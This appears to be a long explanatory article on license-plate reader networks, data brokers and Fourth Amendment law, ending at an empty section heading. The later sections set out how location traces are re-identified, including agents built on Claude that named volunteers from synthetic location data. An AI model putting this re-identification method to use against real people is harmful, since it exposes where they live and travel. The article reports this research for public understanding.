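# AI-enabled surveillance and predictive policing: license-plate readers, data brokers and the law

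## What is AI-enabled data aggregation, and who does it?

AI-enabled data aggregation means gathering records about people from many sources, joining them by computer, and searching the result for a person, a place or a pattern. Police forces, federal agencies, insurers and advertisers all do it. In May 2026 a deputy sheriff in Tulsa County, Oklahoma, saw a car with a California plate change lanes without signalling. He was not investigating any reported crime. He typed the plate number into the national database of Flock Safety, an Atlanta company that supplies roadside cameras to police, and got back 50 sightings of the car in several states over about a month. He then stopped the driver, Melisa Kyle, asked her about those journeys, searched the car and found methamphetamine. On October 1 a federal judge, Sara Hill, threw the evidence out, according to Smalley (2026), in *Oklahoma judge's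 Flock ruling shows the power of Supreme Court's digital evidence decision*. Police1's *Judge rules Okla. deputy's warrantless ALPR search violated Fourth Amendment* (2026) adds that Hill found the deputy began following the car only because of its plates.

Those 50 records came from automated license-plate readers (ALPRs), which are cameras that photograph passing vehicles and use software to read each plate and store it with the time and place. They record every car that passes, whether or not police are looking for it, so Kyle's month of travel was in the database before the deputy had heard of her.

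Data brokers do something similar with other kinds of data. A data broker is a company that collects or buys personal data about people who are not its customers and sells it, or access to it. California law defines a broker in almost the same way, as a business that knowingly collects and sells the personal information of consumers with whom it has no direct relationship, according to the *Delete Request and Opt-Out Platform (DROP)* page of CalPrivacy, the state's privacy regulator. The missing relationship matters because people can read the privacy policy of a shop they use, but they have usually never heard of the firm that bought the shop's records.

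### From collection to action

Five steps lead from a car passing a camera to a deputy opening its boot: collection, storage, joining with other data, analysis and action. Different organisations usually handle different steps.

Private companies do most of the collecting. Flock makes most of the plate readers in the United States, and Axon and Motorola Solutions sell competing ones. Police departments put up the cameras, as do schools, businesses, residential communities, parks and places of worship, according to BGR's *Flock Cameras Are Tracking More Than License Plates*. App makers collect phone locations. Data brokers draw on many kinds of daily activity. *Opt-Out Obstacles* (2026), a report by Democratic staff on Congress's Joint Economic Committee, mentions website visits, purchases, workouts logged in fitness apps and donations to causes.

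Flock says its customers own what their cameras record, yet thousands of agencies can search one another's data. How far back a search can reach depends on how long the data is kept. In August 2026 the company announced that it would cut its standard retention period from 30 days to seven, with longer storage for evidence tied to a case number (Rankin and Lauer 2026, *Flock Safety says it will totally be better*, Associated Press). Brokers often keep far more. In 2023 a breach at one of them, National Public Data, exposed records on an estimated 270 million Americans, nearly eight in ten, according to the Joint Economic Committee Minority.

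Matching records across databases can link data about a thing to a particular person. A plate number doesn't identify anyone until someone matches it to a vehicle registration. A phone's advertising identifier, the resettable code advertisers use to recognise the device, doesn't identify its owner either, but the address where the phone is kept at night usually will. Engineers call this matching entity resolution, which means using computers to decide which records in different databases refer to the same person. Data brokers do it commercially. *Privacy Without Remedy* (Gueorguieva, King and colleagues, 2026) describes how brokers combine public records, phone locations and web and app tracking into individual profiles, then compute "consumer scores" from a mixture of facts and guesses.

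Analysis ranges from a simple lookup to a risk score. Flock's software also logs the make, model, colour and identifying details of each vehicle. Fortune (2026) reported that an officer can search without a plate number by typing a description, such as a colour or a bumper sticker, and that the query runs across thousands of jurisdictions at once.

Local police use the results to stop cars. Federal immigration officers have used Flock data to arrest people, as Mike Ludwig reported for Truthout in July 2026. Government agencies also buy data from brokers. California now makes brokers disclose whether they have sold data to or shared it with governments and police, and The Capitol Forum's *California Data Broker Registry Reveals Dozens of Brokers Selling Consumers' Data* (2026) counted dozens that had. *The Data Brokers Selling US Data to Foreign Actors, According to California* (2026), from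 the Washington privacy group EPIC, lists the 33 brokers that reported selling data to or sharing it with China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. Thirteen of the 33 also named the federal government as a recipient, and six named law enforcement. The registry is a rough guide at best, because brokers fill in the entries themselves and seven of the 33 later told EPIC that they had wrongly reported foreign dealings.

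The whole chain can run without any police. Gueorguieva and colleagues describe how General Motors was found in 2024 to be selling its customers' driving data to two brokers without the customers' consent. The brokers used the data to build risk scores for car insurers, and some drivers then lost cover or paid more. General Motors settled with the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer-protection agency, and may not sell individual customers' data for five years. The affected drivers saw only a refusal or a higher bill, and had no obvious way to trace it back to data from their car.

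### Why a month of sightings differs from one

Anyone on the pavement can watch a car go by, and an officer learns almost nothing from one record of a car crossing a junction at ten past eight on a Tuesday. From a month of such records, the officer can infer a good deal that no single record contains. The last camera to record the car each night and the first each morning are probably near the driver's home, and the weekday destination is probably work. A trip at the same hour every Friday or Sunday suggests that the driver attends religious services, and repeated visits to a hospital district suggest an illness.

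Under what lawyers call the mosaic idea, pieces of data that reveal little alone can reveal much more when combined. The law-review article *When Enough is Enough* describes the result as a composite of a person's habits and relationships. Some records are revealing on their own, so one plate read outside an abortion clinic may be more sensitive than a hundred on a ring road. According to Ludwig, the Institute for Justice, a public-interest law firm that is suing over plate readers, found them beside an abortion clinic, a halfway house, an immigration lawyer's office, a church and a mosque.

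The idea matters in law because the Fourth Amendment to the United States Constitution forbids unreasonable searches and allows warrants only "upon probable cause" (text reprinted in Bomboy, 2026, *Justices say police access to geofence data falls under Fourth Amendment protection*). A warrant is a judge's written order authorising police to search a particular place or seize particular people or things. Probable cause is a reasonable basis, in known facts, for believing that someone has committed a crime or that a search will turn up evidence of one. Reasonable suspicion is a weaker standard, met by specific facts that point to possible crime. It lets an officer stop someone briefly but does not justify a full search for evidence.

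A court must first decide whether the police conducted a "search". Under the mosaic theory, a judge should decide this by looking at the surveillance as a whole. Following a car for three months might then need a warrant even though following it for three minutes would not, an example the law professor Matthew Tokson gives in *The "Mosaic Theory" and the Aftermath of Carpenter* (2020).

Sceptics reply that adding lawful acts together cannot produce an unlawful one. According to a commentary on the legal site Lawfare, Judge David Sentelle argued on a federal appeals court that if police may lawfully observe a driver on the highway once, they may do it many times. *The Mosaic Theory of the Fourth Amendment* (2012), by Orin Kerr, makes the fullest version of this case. Courts judged each step of an investigation separately until *United States v. Jones*, the Supreme Court's 2012 decision on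 satellite tracking of a car. Kerr thinks they should return to that approach, partly because the alternative raises many questions that courts would struggle to answer, such as how many days make a mosaic and whether records from two agencies count together. An officer needs to know before he searches whether the search is lawful, and he can know this under the step-by-step rule.

That is a real advantage, but the argument equates a stored archive with many separate glances, and they differ in at least one important way. To see Kyle's month of travel by ordinary means, police would have had to follow her from the first day, and they had no reason to pick her. Michael Soyfer of the Institute for Justice objects in Ludwig's report that police can go back and reconstruct the movements of someone whom nobody suspected when the cameras recorded them.

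The Supreme Court has moved away from the sceptic's view on phone location records. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), it considered seven days of records in aggregate and held that obtaining them was a search, as *The Mosaic Theory's Two Steps* explains. In *Chatrie v. United States*, decided on June 29, 2026, it extended the protection to a few hours of location data held by an app company, according to the UNC School of Government's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026). Neither case concerned plate readers, on which judges disagree. A federal judge in Norfolk, Virginia, held that fixed cameras on public roads do not follow drivers constantly enough to capture the whole of their movements. Smalley reports that the case is under appeal, and that courts had consistently ruled the same way until Hill's ruling.

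The Norfolk judge found too few sightings for the aggregation argument to succeed, but he did not say that aggregation is irrelevant. Flock reports more than 20 billion vehicle scans a month, or roughly 83 for each of the country's approximately 240 million licensed drivers. Kyle's 50 sightings were below that average. Individual totals vary widely, since a commuter in a city full of cameras may pass dozens in a week and a farmer none. Storing scans for seven days instead of 30 would reduce the average to about 19 on file per driver, though a week is also the length of record at issue in *Carpenter*.

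Flock lost a contract in Oshkosh, Wisconsin, over the same argument. At a council meeting on April 21, 2026, a Flock executive told the city that the system did not produce a "pattern" or "heat map" of anyone's movements, and the council approved the contract that day. By the next evening it had voted to revoke the contract, because the software does draw a heat map showing where cameras have photographed a vehicle over up to a month. Ludwig reported that Flock called the error "a minor nuance" and maintained that its system "does not create a pattern of life". Flock is drawing the same distinction as the sceptic, that the map holds only individual photographs, each taken from a public road. The council evidently considered a month of those photographs on one map to be a record of somebody's movements.

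### Identifying, tracking and predicting

Arguments about surveillance often conflate three uses of the same records, each of which puts different people at risk and is prone to different mistakes.

Identifying someone means starting from an event and looking for the person involved. In *Chatrie*, a man had robbed a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia, on May 20, 2019, and police asked Google for the location data of phones in and around the building. The request also covered everyone else nearby. A tower dump, which is a demand for records of all the phones that connected to a cell tower during a given period, works the same way. The federal judge in Mississippi who ruled such demands unconstitutional in August 2026 acknowledged how useful they are for finding "previously unknown" people, Court Watch reported. Searching plate-reader data for a car of a certain colour with a certain sticker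 is also a way of identifying someone. The main danger is picking out the wrong person.

Tracking means choosing a person, or a car that stands in for one, and searching for their movements, as the deputy did when he searched for Kyle's plate. Other drivers' records stay in the database, but he never looks at them, so the search intrudes on one person, and the risk is that he had no good reason to choose her. A jealous husband with a police login could also use tracking to follow his wife. The errors are ordinary, such as a misread plate or a borrowed car.

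Prediction uses past records to forecast events, such as burglaries clustering on certain blocks next week or a certain driver having an accident. The General Motors scores were predictions of this kind. Mistakes are much harder to catch in predictions than in identifications. A man whom police wrongly identify as a robber may have an alibi, but if a man with a one-in-ten risk score does nothing, that doesn't show the score was wrong, because nine in ten people with that score were expected to do nothing. The only way to find out whether the scores are any good is to compare many forecasts with what happened afterwards.

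In practice, one use leads to another. The Oklahoma deputy tracked a car, then treated its route as a reason to suspect it carried drugs. He made that inference himself, though some products now offer to automate such inferences.

### How large the business is

Flock operates in more than 5,000 communities across 49 states, according to Fortune in August 2026. That month, the company's own count was more than 6,000 municipalities and more than 120,000 active cameras, according to the Washington Examiner's *Flock CEO outlines policy changes after uproar over 'surveillance' network*. Flock's camera count exceeds the total of a little over 113,000 that Ludwig gave for all makers in July, perhaps because the company counts cameras that outsiders have missed. The safest estimate is that the country has more than 100,000 plate readers.

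Tokson's *Courts Are Striking Down Warrantless Flock Camera Use* (2026) noted on November 10 that more than 80 cities had cancelled ALPR contracts or declined to renew them. On December 2, Flock announced that it was cutting 391 of its 1,409 jobs after growing less than it had expected, according to ABC News' *Flock Safety cuts 28% of workforce, vows new safeguards* (2026). Eighty cancellations is still a small share of more than 5,000 communities.

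The data broker market is worth much more and is harder to measure. The National Consumer Law Center's *What States Can Do* (2026) values it at nearly $289 billion in 2024 and cites a projection of more than $512 billion by 2033. Gueorguieva and colleagues cite $462 billion by 2031, which is consistent with roughly the same growth rate of six or seven per cent a year. Most of the money comes from marketing, so these figures don't measure government surveillance, and no comparable total exists for what police and federal agencies spend.

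California's data broker registry listed 581 firms in June 2026, the most since it opened in 2020, according to CalPrivacy's *Privacy Momentum Builds* (2026). They include General Motors, T-Mobile and LexisNexis, as Bloomberg Government's *California Reveals Brokers Selling Data to AI Firms and Overseas* (2026) reported, along with many that few consumers would recognise. The true number is probably higher. Michael Macko, CalPrivacy's head of enforcement, told its board in May that he was "not convinced" that every broker who should register had done so, according to Bloomberg Government's *California Privacy Agency Ratchets Up Probes Into Data Brokers* (2026). His staff were investigating firms that may have failed to register.

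## How does a network of plate readers track a car?

The tracking happens in a database, after the readers have photographed the car. A user searches for every photograph of that car and gets them back in chronological order, as the Oklahoma deputy did with Melisa Kyle's car.

### From a photograph to a record

The camera usually stands on a roadside pole and covers traffic in one direction. A passing vehicle triggers it, day or night. According to the Institute for Justice's *Plaintiffs' Memorandum in Support of Their Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2025), a Flock witness in the lawsuit over Norfolk's cameras testified that the cameras photograph 97% of passing cars and miss mainly those hidden behind another car.

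Software then reads the plate in two stages. Plate detection finds the part of the image that holds the plate, and character recognition turns its characters into text. Darkness, rain, dirt or a tilted plate can make a 3 look like a 7. Flock's witness said that 93% of plates are read correctly. *Brief of Amici Curiae* (Wasserman, 2026), a court filing for the Innocence Project, cites a survey by Muhammad Murtaza Khan and colleagues in which some plate-reading models misread more than one plate in ten.

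Flock has marketed its record of each vehicle's appearance as a "Vehicle Fingerprint". The record includes the make, model, colour, body type, the state that issued the plate, and details such as a broken taillight, a roof rack or a window sticker. An officer can use it to find a car whose plate the camera failed to read.

The camera sends all this to a remote server, along with the time and its location. Police access the records through a website or phone app, and each department decides which staff may log in.

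### Alerts and searches

The software compares each new plate with a hot list of plates that police are looking for. Flock's standard list draws on FBI files, state databases and the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, and officers can add plates themselves. If a plate matches, officers with access to that camera get an alert within moments showing the time and place of the detection. In Norfolk, fewer than 2% of vehicle detections set off an alert, according to the Institute for Justice.

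Officers don't need a list to run a historical search. They type a whole plate, part of one or a description, and get every stored photograph that matches. They can also ask for every car that one camera photographed during a given hour. Flock will plot one vehicle's results on what it calls a "Vehicle Journey Map". The police department in Roseville, California, describes searching as the more common of its two uses of plate readers. Police searched Norfolk's data more than 230,000 times in about two years.

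Sending alerts requires much less storage than searching past records. A system that only sent alerts could delete a photograph a second after finding no match and still catch stolen cars. Police keep the other 98% of Norfolk's records because they may want to search them later. A person can therefore support using plate readers to find stolen cars without supporting a database of everyone else's.

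### Searching without a plate number

Officers can type quite informal descriptions. Wasserman quotes Flock's own example, "red pickup with a dog in the bed". Police have also typed descriptions of people. Bruce Schneier's July 2026 post, *On Flock License Plate Tracking Cameras*, relays the news site 404 Media's finding that departments had run at least hundreds of such searches, including one for a "person on skateboard". Flock Safety's *Automated License Plate Readers and the Fourth Amendment* (updated August 2025) maintains that its system cannot search specifically for images of people. Perhaps those searches ran on Flock's video cameras rather than its plate readers, though a passerby would hardly notice the difference.

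Other functions look for relationships between records. Convoy Analysis lists cars that the cameras have repeatedly photographed at the same places around the same times. The drivers may be accomplices, or colleagues who live on the same street. Real-Time Routing uses past journeys to suggest which way a car will go next. Norfolk has bought neither, and Flock's witness agreed that an officer could do the same work by hand. Software makes this kind of work fast enough to do on a hunch. An officer can also find frequent visitors without these functions. If the officer pulls up several Sundays of photographs from a camera beside a church, the plates that recur probably belong to the regular congregation.

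Police usually need a car's registration to identify its owner, but Flock has piloted a tool that links vehicles to their owners and to other people associated with them. Wasserman, citing a May 2025 report by 404 Media, writes that the tool's sources included hacked or leaked data. After a public outcry, Flock said the product would not supply stolen data.

### Other departments' cameras

A department that uses Flock can search other agencies' plate-reader records as well as its own. Each customer decides which agencies may search its records, and Flock encourages customers to share. One query can cover the records of every agency that has granted the department access.

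Flock counts 120,000 cameras and 6,000 municipalities, an average of about 20 cameras each. A town with 20 cameras and access to a quarter of the network could search 30,000. Flock uses this wider access as a selling point. In letters that help cities justify buying without competing bids, it describes its products as the only route to "an ever-increasing amount of cameras and data", including cameras that homeowners' associations and businesses own. Norfolk's police considered no other supplier, because several neighbouring cities already used Flock and only Flock would let them share data with those cities.

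Norfolk police can also search 43 cameras in the city that they do not own, according to *Opening Brief of Appellants* (Soyfer and Frommer, 2026). The public housing authority and Norfolk State University bought some of them, and Flock arranged access to others at Home Depot and Lowe's stores at no cost to the police. The drivers' lawyers also say that Norfolk had shared its own data with hundreds of other agencies.

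How far a search reaches depends on settings and state law. Roseville shares data with 37 California agencies and no federal ones. Since July 2025, a Virginia statute has limited Norfolk's sharing to agencies in the state. Rankin and Lauer reported that Flock promised in August 2026 to let customers choose the types of offence for which outsiders may search their records. A city could then allow searches for murder inquiries and block those for immigration. This setting would rely on officers giving the true reason for a search.

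### Two drivers in Norfolk

The fullest public account of what a network holds about one driver comes from the Norfolk case. According to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia's *Opinion and Order* (2026), the city had 176 cameras in about 75 clusters, with up to four at a single junction. Police first planned for 20 cameras but kept adding more. They chose sites from maps of violent crime and emergency calls, then covered the main roads into the city and the routes a criminal might take to avoid the other cameras. Each camera costs the city $2,500 a year.

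Lee Schmidt, a Navy veteran from Norfolk, and Crystal Arrington, a home healthcare worker from nearby Portsmouth, sued the city. Between February 19 and early July 2025, its cameras recorded Schmidt's plate 475 times and Arrington's 325 times, or about 3.5 and 2.4 times a day. The city objected that these totals include duplicates taken by one camera seconds apart, and its own average was two to three a day. The drivers' lawyers objected that the totals leave out photographs in which the software failed to read the whole plate. Both objections are probably right. If the cameras misread Schmidt's plate at the rate Flock's witness gave for plates in general, the database held about 36 more photographs of his car under wrong numbers.

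Norfolk police could not have retrieved all 475 sightings at once, because the city kept records for 30 days and, from July 2025, for 21. At the rate cameras recorded Schmidt, a 21-day archive holds about 74 sightings and a seven-day archive, Flock's new standard, holds about 25. Officers may still download records and keep them longer. No officer had looked up either driver outside the lawsuit.

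From 74 sightings, an officer could have worked out roughly when Schmidt tended to leave home and return, and noticed a day that broke the pattern, because four of the cameras stand on a main road just outside his neighbourhood. The officer could not have seen who was driving and would usually not have known where the car stopped. On days with more than one sighting, the sightings were on average 45 to 50 minutes and 2.5 to 3.5 miles apart, which leaves time for a medical appointment or for sitting in traffic. The cars in these records were also among the most photographed 5% of vehicles, so the police have fewer sightings of nearly every other vehicle.

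The two sides measured the gaps in camera coverage differently. The city pointed to its roughly 1,700 miles of road, which works out to one cluster of cameras for every 23 miles. The drivers' expert, a professor of applied mathematics at Williams College, generated 15,000 realistic trips through Norfolk and found that the cameras would have photographed the car on 78.7% of them. Most trips passed at least two cameras, and for half of those an officer could reconstruct at least half the route.

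Both figures can be true, because police put the cameras at junctions that most trips pass through. The figure for journeys is the better measure of what the archive holds about a person, since nobody drives on all of a city's roads equally. A weakness of the expert's result is that it assumes drivers generally take the quickest way between two cameras. The judge, Mark Davis, treated that as modelling, quite different from a record of where someone went, when he ruled for the city. But police do make such inferences. In another case, a Norfolk officer testified that he had used Flock data to reconstruct a suspect's route and disprove the man's account of it.

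Sharing data across a region adds much more to the record of some drivers than others. Counting all the Flock cameras in the Hampton Roads region, rather than only Norfolk's, raised Schmidt's total from 475 to 526 and Arrington's from 324, by her lawyers' count, to 849. Arrington lives in one city and often drives in another, and most of the record of her movements came from cameras outside Norfolk's network.

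### How false alerts arise

Misreads matter most when they match the hot list. The expected number is a simple product:

false alerts = reads × misread rate × chance that a misread plate is on the hot list

Suppose a city's cameras read 1,000,000 plates a day, misread 2% of them, and one in 1,000 misread plates matches a listed one. The cameras would misread 20,000 plates and send 20 false alerts a day. The share of alerts that are false depends on how many wanted cars pass the cameras. If eight do, 20 of the 28 alerts, or 71%, are wrong, even though the software read 98% of plates correctly.

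Police in Roseville, California, checked 1,427 alerts for stolen or felony vehicles from 2023 and 2024 and found that 1,011 of them (71%) came from misreads. The plates that set off alerts are a tiny and unrepresentative share of all the plates the cameras read, so the headline of Techdirt's *California Town Says Flock Cameras Misread License Plates 71% Of The Time* (2026) is wrong. Flock blamed older hardware and the city's choice to mount cameras high, far from traffic and facing only the backs of cars. It also said that performance had since improved significantly, which the department disputed.

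Measured misread rates are well above 2%. The 93% accuracy in Flock's testimony implies a 7% misread rate. A 2021 test by the security research firm IPVM found 10%. Flock disputes that test, but Wasserman notes that a Flock representative told the council of Coralville, Iowa, that plate recognition was "about 90%". The company has also claimed that its cameras read more than 96% of characters correctly in optimal conditions, which may be no better than reading 93% of whole plates correctly. A plate often has seven characters, and if each had an independent 96% chance of being read correctly, the whole plate would be right only 75% of the time (0.96⁷). Real errors tend to cluster on dirty or badly lit plates, so the true figure for whole plates should be higher than 75%.

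Norfolk's cameras logged 41,148,215 vehicles in the 29 days to April 27, 2025, or about 1.4 million a day. The police department's public page gives about a million a month, presumably because it counts each car once. Roseville's 1,011 false alerts over two years, or 1.4 a day, allow a rough estimate of the chance that a misread plate is on the list. A dozen cameras as busy as Norfolk's would read about 100,000 plates a day and misread 7,000 of them, which makes the chance about one in 5,000. If Roseville's cameras read more plates than that, the chance was smaller.

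| Case | Reads a day | Misread rate | Chance of a match | False alerts a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illustration | 1,000,000 | 2% | 1 in 1,000 | 20 |
| Norfolk's reads, Flock's misread rate | 1,420,000 | 7% | 1 in 1,000 | 99 |
| The same, with the chance estimated from Roseville | 1,420,000 | 7% | 1 in 5,000 | 20 |

The last row is a guess at the scale for a city of Norfolk's size, and it would change with a different hot list. Roseville's count covers only stolen and felony vehicles, but some departments also list plates for less serious reasons.

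Some false alerts begin with a plate that the software read correctly, so better cameras would not prevent them. One cause is an outdated list. Police in Jackson Township, Ohio, detained Michael Smith over a missing child whom Cleveland police had already found, because nobody had taken his plate off the list. Another cause is that different states issue the same combinations of characters. Colorado officers stopped a family's SUV, which had Colorado plates, on an alert for a motorcycle from Montana.

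Incomplete entries also cause false matches. In 2026 Los Angeles police meant to list a stolen New Jersey plate, 34 03 DTM, but the entry left out the small middle digits and read 34 DTM. Flock's software matched it to a Range Rover in Minnesota with the plate 34 10 DTM, and police detained the driver, a motoring writer. A Flock spokesman quoted by Schneier said the system had worked as intended, since officers often have only part of a plate and want an alert for any plate that contains it. An officer in the case said that four other cars with similar plates were setting off alerts around Minnesota that week. An entry missing two digits can match a hundred possible plates, and it can cause false alerts in every department that uses the list.

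Cameras also miss some cars. Roseville's police complained to Flock about missing records, and in at least two cases the unrecorded car belonged to a criminal suspect. A misread plate causes the same problem in a historical search, because the photograph is filed under the wrong number. Someone searching for the correct plate won't find it and may wrongly conclude that the car was never there.

Roseville checks each alert in stages to catch false ones. A dispatcher compares the photograph with the listed plate to catch misreads, then asks the agency that listed the car whether it is still looking for it, to catch stale entries. An officer who finds the car must read the plate in person and repeat it to the dispatcher before stopping anyone. The Roseville Police Department says that none of its 1,011 misreads led to a stop or an arrest. In San Francisco in 2009, a plate reader misread a 3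 as a 7, and officers acting on the alert held Denise Green at gunpoint and did not check her plate until about 20 minutes later.

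## How do data brokers get a person's location and identity?

Data brokers get location data from phone carriers, cars, advertising auctions and code inside apps. A plate reader records cars only where it is installed, but a phone can record its position anywhere its owner takes it, including indoors. In 2024 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) took action against the Virginia broker Gravy Analytics. According to the FTC's *In the Matter of Gravy Analytics, Inc., and Venntel, Inc*, the broker claimed to process more than 17 billion location signals a day from about a billion devices, or roughly 17 per device. By comparison, Norfolk's plate readers recorded Lee Schmidt's car 3.5 times a day.

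### Code inside apps

App makers usually add software development kits (SDKs), packages of ready-made code that other companies supply to show ads or analyse users. When a user lets an app see the phone's location, every SDK in the app gets the same access, because phones have no separate permission for SDKs.

Some brokers supply their own software kits. One company claimed to collect data from 40 million phones through a kit in 400 apps, including Muslim prayer apps, and its data reached the American military through another firm. Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, describes the case in *Uncovering Webloc* (2026).

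Other kits come from advertising companies, and an app's maker may not realise that they send location data. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF, 2026), a digital-rights group, read the instructions for dozens of popular advertising kits and singled out four that collect location by default. It also recorded the network traffic of two Android apps, a QR-code scanner and a speedometer. Both sent precise coordinates to BidMachine, which had stated in its instructions that it did not collect them. BidMachine corrected the instructions after EFF asked about them, but continued to collect location by default. People have downloaded the scanner more than 50 million times, and neither app asked its users before sharing their location. Speedometer users could turn off the location permission, but the app cannot work without it.

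### Advertising auctions

Many apps sell their ad space by auction in the fraction of a second before an ad appears, a process called real-time bidding. The app sends an exchange a bid request, a short description of the phone and its user. The exchange passes the request to dozens or hundreds of companies, and the highest bidder shows its ad. The losing bidders also receive the data, and staff at the FTC (2024) noted that few technical controls, if any, stop them from keeping it.

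The FTC's *In the Matter of Mobilewalla, Inc* alleges that Mobilewalla, a data broker in Georgia, stored data from advertising auctions it had lost, although the exchanges' terms forbade this. Each bid request contained the phone's advertising identifier, the time, the name of the app and, if the user had location sharing on, precise coordinates. Mobilewalla estimated that about 60% of its consumer data between January 2018 and June 2020 came from auctions. In 2019, it collected about 273 million advertising identifiers paired with locations.

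An average European's data goes out in this way a few hundred times a day, according to Citizen Lab. The trial lawyer Jackson (2026), in *Your Phone Sends Your Location 747 Times a Day*, claims that an American's phone broadcasts its exact location 747 times a day. That number is almost certainly too high, because requests from phones with location sharing off don't contain exact locations.

Brokers also buy from one another, so a location point may be resold several times before it reaches its final buyer. After hackers broke into Gravy Analytics in 2025, the stolen files pointed to thousands of apps as possible sources, but many of the apps' developers told journalists they had no relationship with the company. Users may not have knowingly agreed to these sales. One Gravy supplier asked users for their location on a screen headed "Let's get you some cash", which did not mention brokers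 or government buyers. The broker Mobilewalla typically checked the privacy notices of only three to five apps per supplier, even when the supplier drew on thousands.

### Carriers and cars

A phone company can locate a phone without any app, because the phone must connect to nearby towers to work. American carriers used to sell access to this location data. According to Techdirt, those who obtained it included bounty hunters, stalkers and a sheriff who misused it. In 2024 the Federal Communications Commission set fines totaling $196 million for AT&T, Verizon and T-Mobile. AT&T and Verizon argued that the regulator had denied them a jury trial, but the Supreme Court rejected that argument eight to one in June 2026.

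Many new cars use their own mobile connection to send location and driving data to the manufacturer. The FTC alleged that General Motors collected drivers' precise locations as often as every three seconds. Readings that frequent show a car's whole route and where it parked, while a plate camera records the car only at a junction.

### Why a trace without names still identifies someone

The advertising identifier lets a broker link a phone's location records into a trace. Without it, the broker would have billions of locations and no way of knowing which belonged to the same phone. Users can reset the identifier, but that may achieve little, because an analyst can link an old identifier that disappears to a new one that begins appearing at the same address at night. Fadilpašić (2026), in *US military troops can still be hit by targeted attacks*, reported that disabling ad tracking did not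 fully protect American soldiers from targeting either.

Brokers have often described location traces as anonymous because they contain no names. In 2013, Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye and colleagues tested that idea with 15 months of phone records from 1.5 million people, which showed, hour by hour, which antenna each phone was near. They picked a few random points from one person's trace and checked whether anyone else's trace contained them all. Four points were enough to single out about 95% of people. *Agentic AI-Powered Re-Identification* (Thees, Müller and Templ, 2026) reports that a later study singled out up to 93% of people in country-scale data.

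A few points are enough to identify a phone's trace because each one rules out nearly every other phone. Suppose that one phone in 1,000 was near a particular antenna in a particular hour. Four unrelated points like that would fit one phone in a trillion. Real points aren't unrelated, since people who share a home often share journeys too, so more phones would match, but one in a trillion leaves a very wide margin. Anyone who knows four places where a colleague was, and when, could probably pick out that colleague's trace and see where else they went.

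A stranger can work in the opposite direction, from the trace to the person, by starting with home and work. Take a city of 1,000,000 people and a phone that spends its nights in a building of 50 residents and its days at a workplace of 200. If where people live had nothing to do with where they work, the expected number of other people who share both would be:

other matches ≈ 50 × 200 ÷ 1,000,000 = 0.01

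There would be about a 1% chance that anyone else fits. Home and work locations are related, because people tend to live near their jobs and some couples work for the same employer. If the phone owner's neighbours were ten times as likely as other residents to work there, the expected number of other matches would rise to 0.1, and the owner would still usually be the only match. The calculation fails for a hospital's staff housing or a university hall of residence, where most of the building may work or study in the same place.

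*How Tough Is Location Anonymization?* (2025) examined the movements of 100,000 people in Japan and found that home and work locations alone were enough to single out about 68% of them. Adding each person's next most visited place raised the share to 91%, and adding another raised it to 98%. The study used map cells much larger than one building, so the 68% figure would probably be higher with location data accurate to a few metres.

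### Putting a name to the address

To name the only match, the stranger still needs a list of who lives in the building and a list of who works for the employer. If both lists are complete, the arithmetic above means that usually only one name will be on both.

Data brokers get some identity data from credit bureaus, the companies that track how people repay their debts. The bureaus hold each person's name, date of birth, Social Security number, phone numbers, and present and past addresses. They sell this part of the file, called the credit header, separately from the record of debts. In December 2024 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, proposed applying the rules on credit reports to credit headers, but it withdrew the proposal in May 2025.

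Brokers fill gaps in the headers with other records. Utility accounts can reveal the address of someone who has never borrowed money, because customers have to give a service address. Property records name owners but not tenants. Divorce and eviction cases can connect a person to relatives and former homes. People-search sites compile much of this material and sell reports to the public. In his statement on Gravy Analytics, Alvaro Bedoya, then an FTC commissioner, cited an older finding that police could "download comprehensive dossiers on almost any adult" from such brokers without a warrant.

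Some firms sell data that already links devices to people. According to the FTC, at least one of Gravy's suppliers advertised a service linking advertising identifiers to names, addresses, email addresses and phone numbers. Mobilewalla bought phone numbers already paired with identifiers. The FTC also accused Kochava, an Idaho broker, of connecting people's names and home addresses to precise locations, according to Bloomberg Government's *FTC to Ban Kochava From Selling Sensitive Location Data* (2026).

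It has become easier to name people from location data without buying a match or an identity file. In a 2007 experiment by John Krumm, a simple program used two weeks of GPS data to infer where 172 drivers lived, looked up the addresses in a free online phone directory, and named about 5% of the drivers. Thees and colleagues gave a similar task to AI agents built on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. They recruited 43 volunteers in Switzerland and generated three weeks of artificial phone location data around each person's real home and workplace. The agents worked out the two addresses, then searched public registers, employers' websites and social media. They named 19 people, 18 of them correctly. The researchers checked by hand and found that only 25 of the 43 could be named from public sources.

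Each attempt took about 17 minutes and cost $2.24, so trying 1,000 phones would cost about $2,240. The volunteers may have been easier to find than most people, since 33 of them appeared by name on a company website and the artificial points formed neat clusters at the two addresses. But the agents used only free sources. They could give up on large apartment blocks because public directories often don't show who lives in which flat. A credit header would supply that information.

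### What police can buy

Citizen Lab's description of Webloc is the most detailed public account of a location product for police. The Israeli company Cobwebs Technologies developed Webloc, and the American firm Penlink now sells it. The product offered data on up to 500 million devices, added new location points every four to 24 hours, and kept three years of location history. These details come largely from documents dated 2021 to 2023, though a Penlink document from 2025 confirms the basic functions.

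A user can draw a boundary on a map and get a list of every device that was inside it during a chosen period, or find devices that were in two or more places. The user can also select one device to see its past movements, view a heat map of where it tends to be by day and by night, and get an alert when it turns up somewhere new. Venntel, Gravy's subsidiary for government customers, sold similar tools. It told potential customers that it had followed one phone for 90 days and found the phone user's "bed down location", workplace and visits to government buildings. Babel Street's Locate X, a competing product, reportedly uses Venntel's data, according to The Record.

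Police in Tucson, Arizona, used Webloc to investigate a series of thefts and burglaries. They searched for phones that had been near the crimes and found an apartment where the phones repeatedly went afterwards. They also found a bar where the suspect worked and a woman who turned out to be his former girlfriend. In Goliad County, Texas, an analyst searched for phones that had been at both an immigration checkpoint and a shop named on a receipt, and found six. The sheriff did not say whether this led to an arrest.

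When police go to a phone company, they usually already have a number, and the company knows who pays for it. With Webloc, they can start from a place and try to identify a person nobody has yet suspected. A request to a carrier also leaves a record outside the police department, and since *Carpenter* police have generally needed a warrant to get a week or more of location history from one. Many agencies search purchased data without a warrant, and whether that is legal is disputed.

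A carrier can record the location of every phone on its network whenever the phone is in contact with a tower, but often only to the area that tower covers. Purchased app data can place a phone within metres, but only if an app on the phone collected its location at the right moment.

### Where the points go wrong

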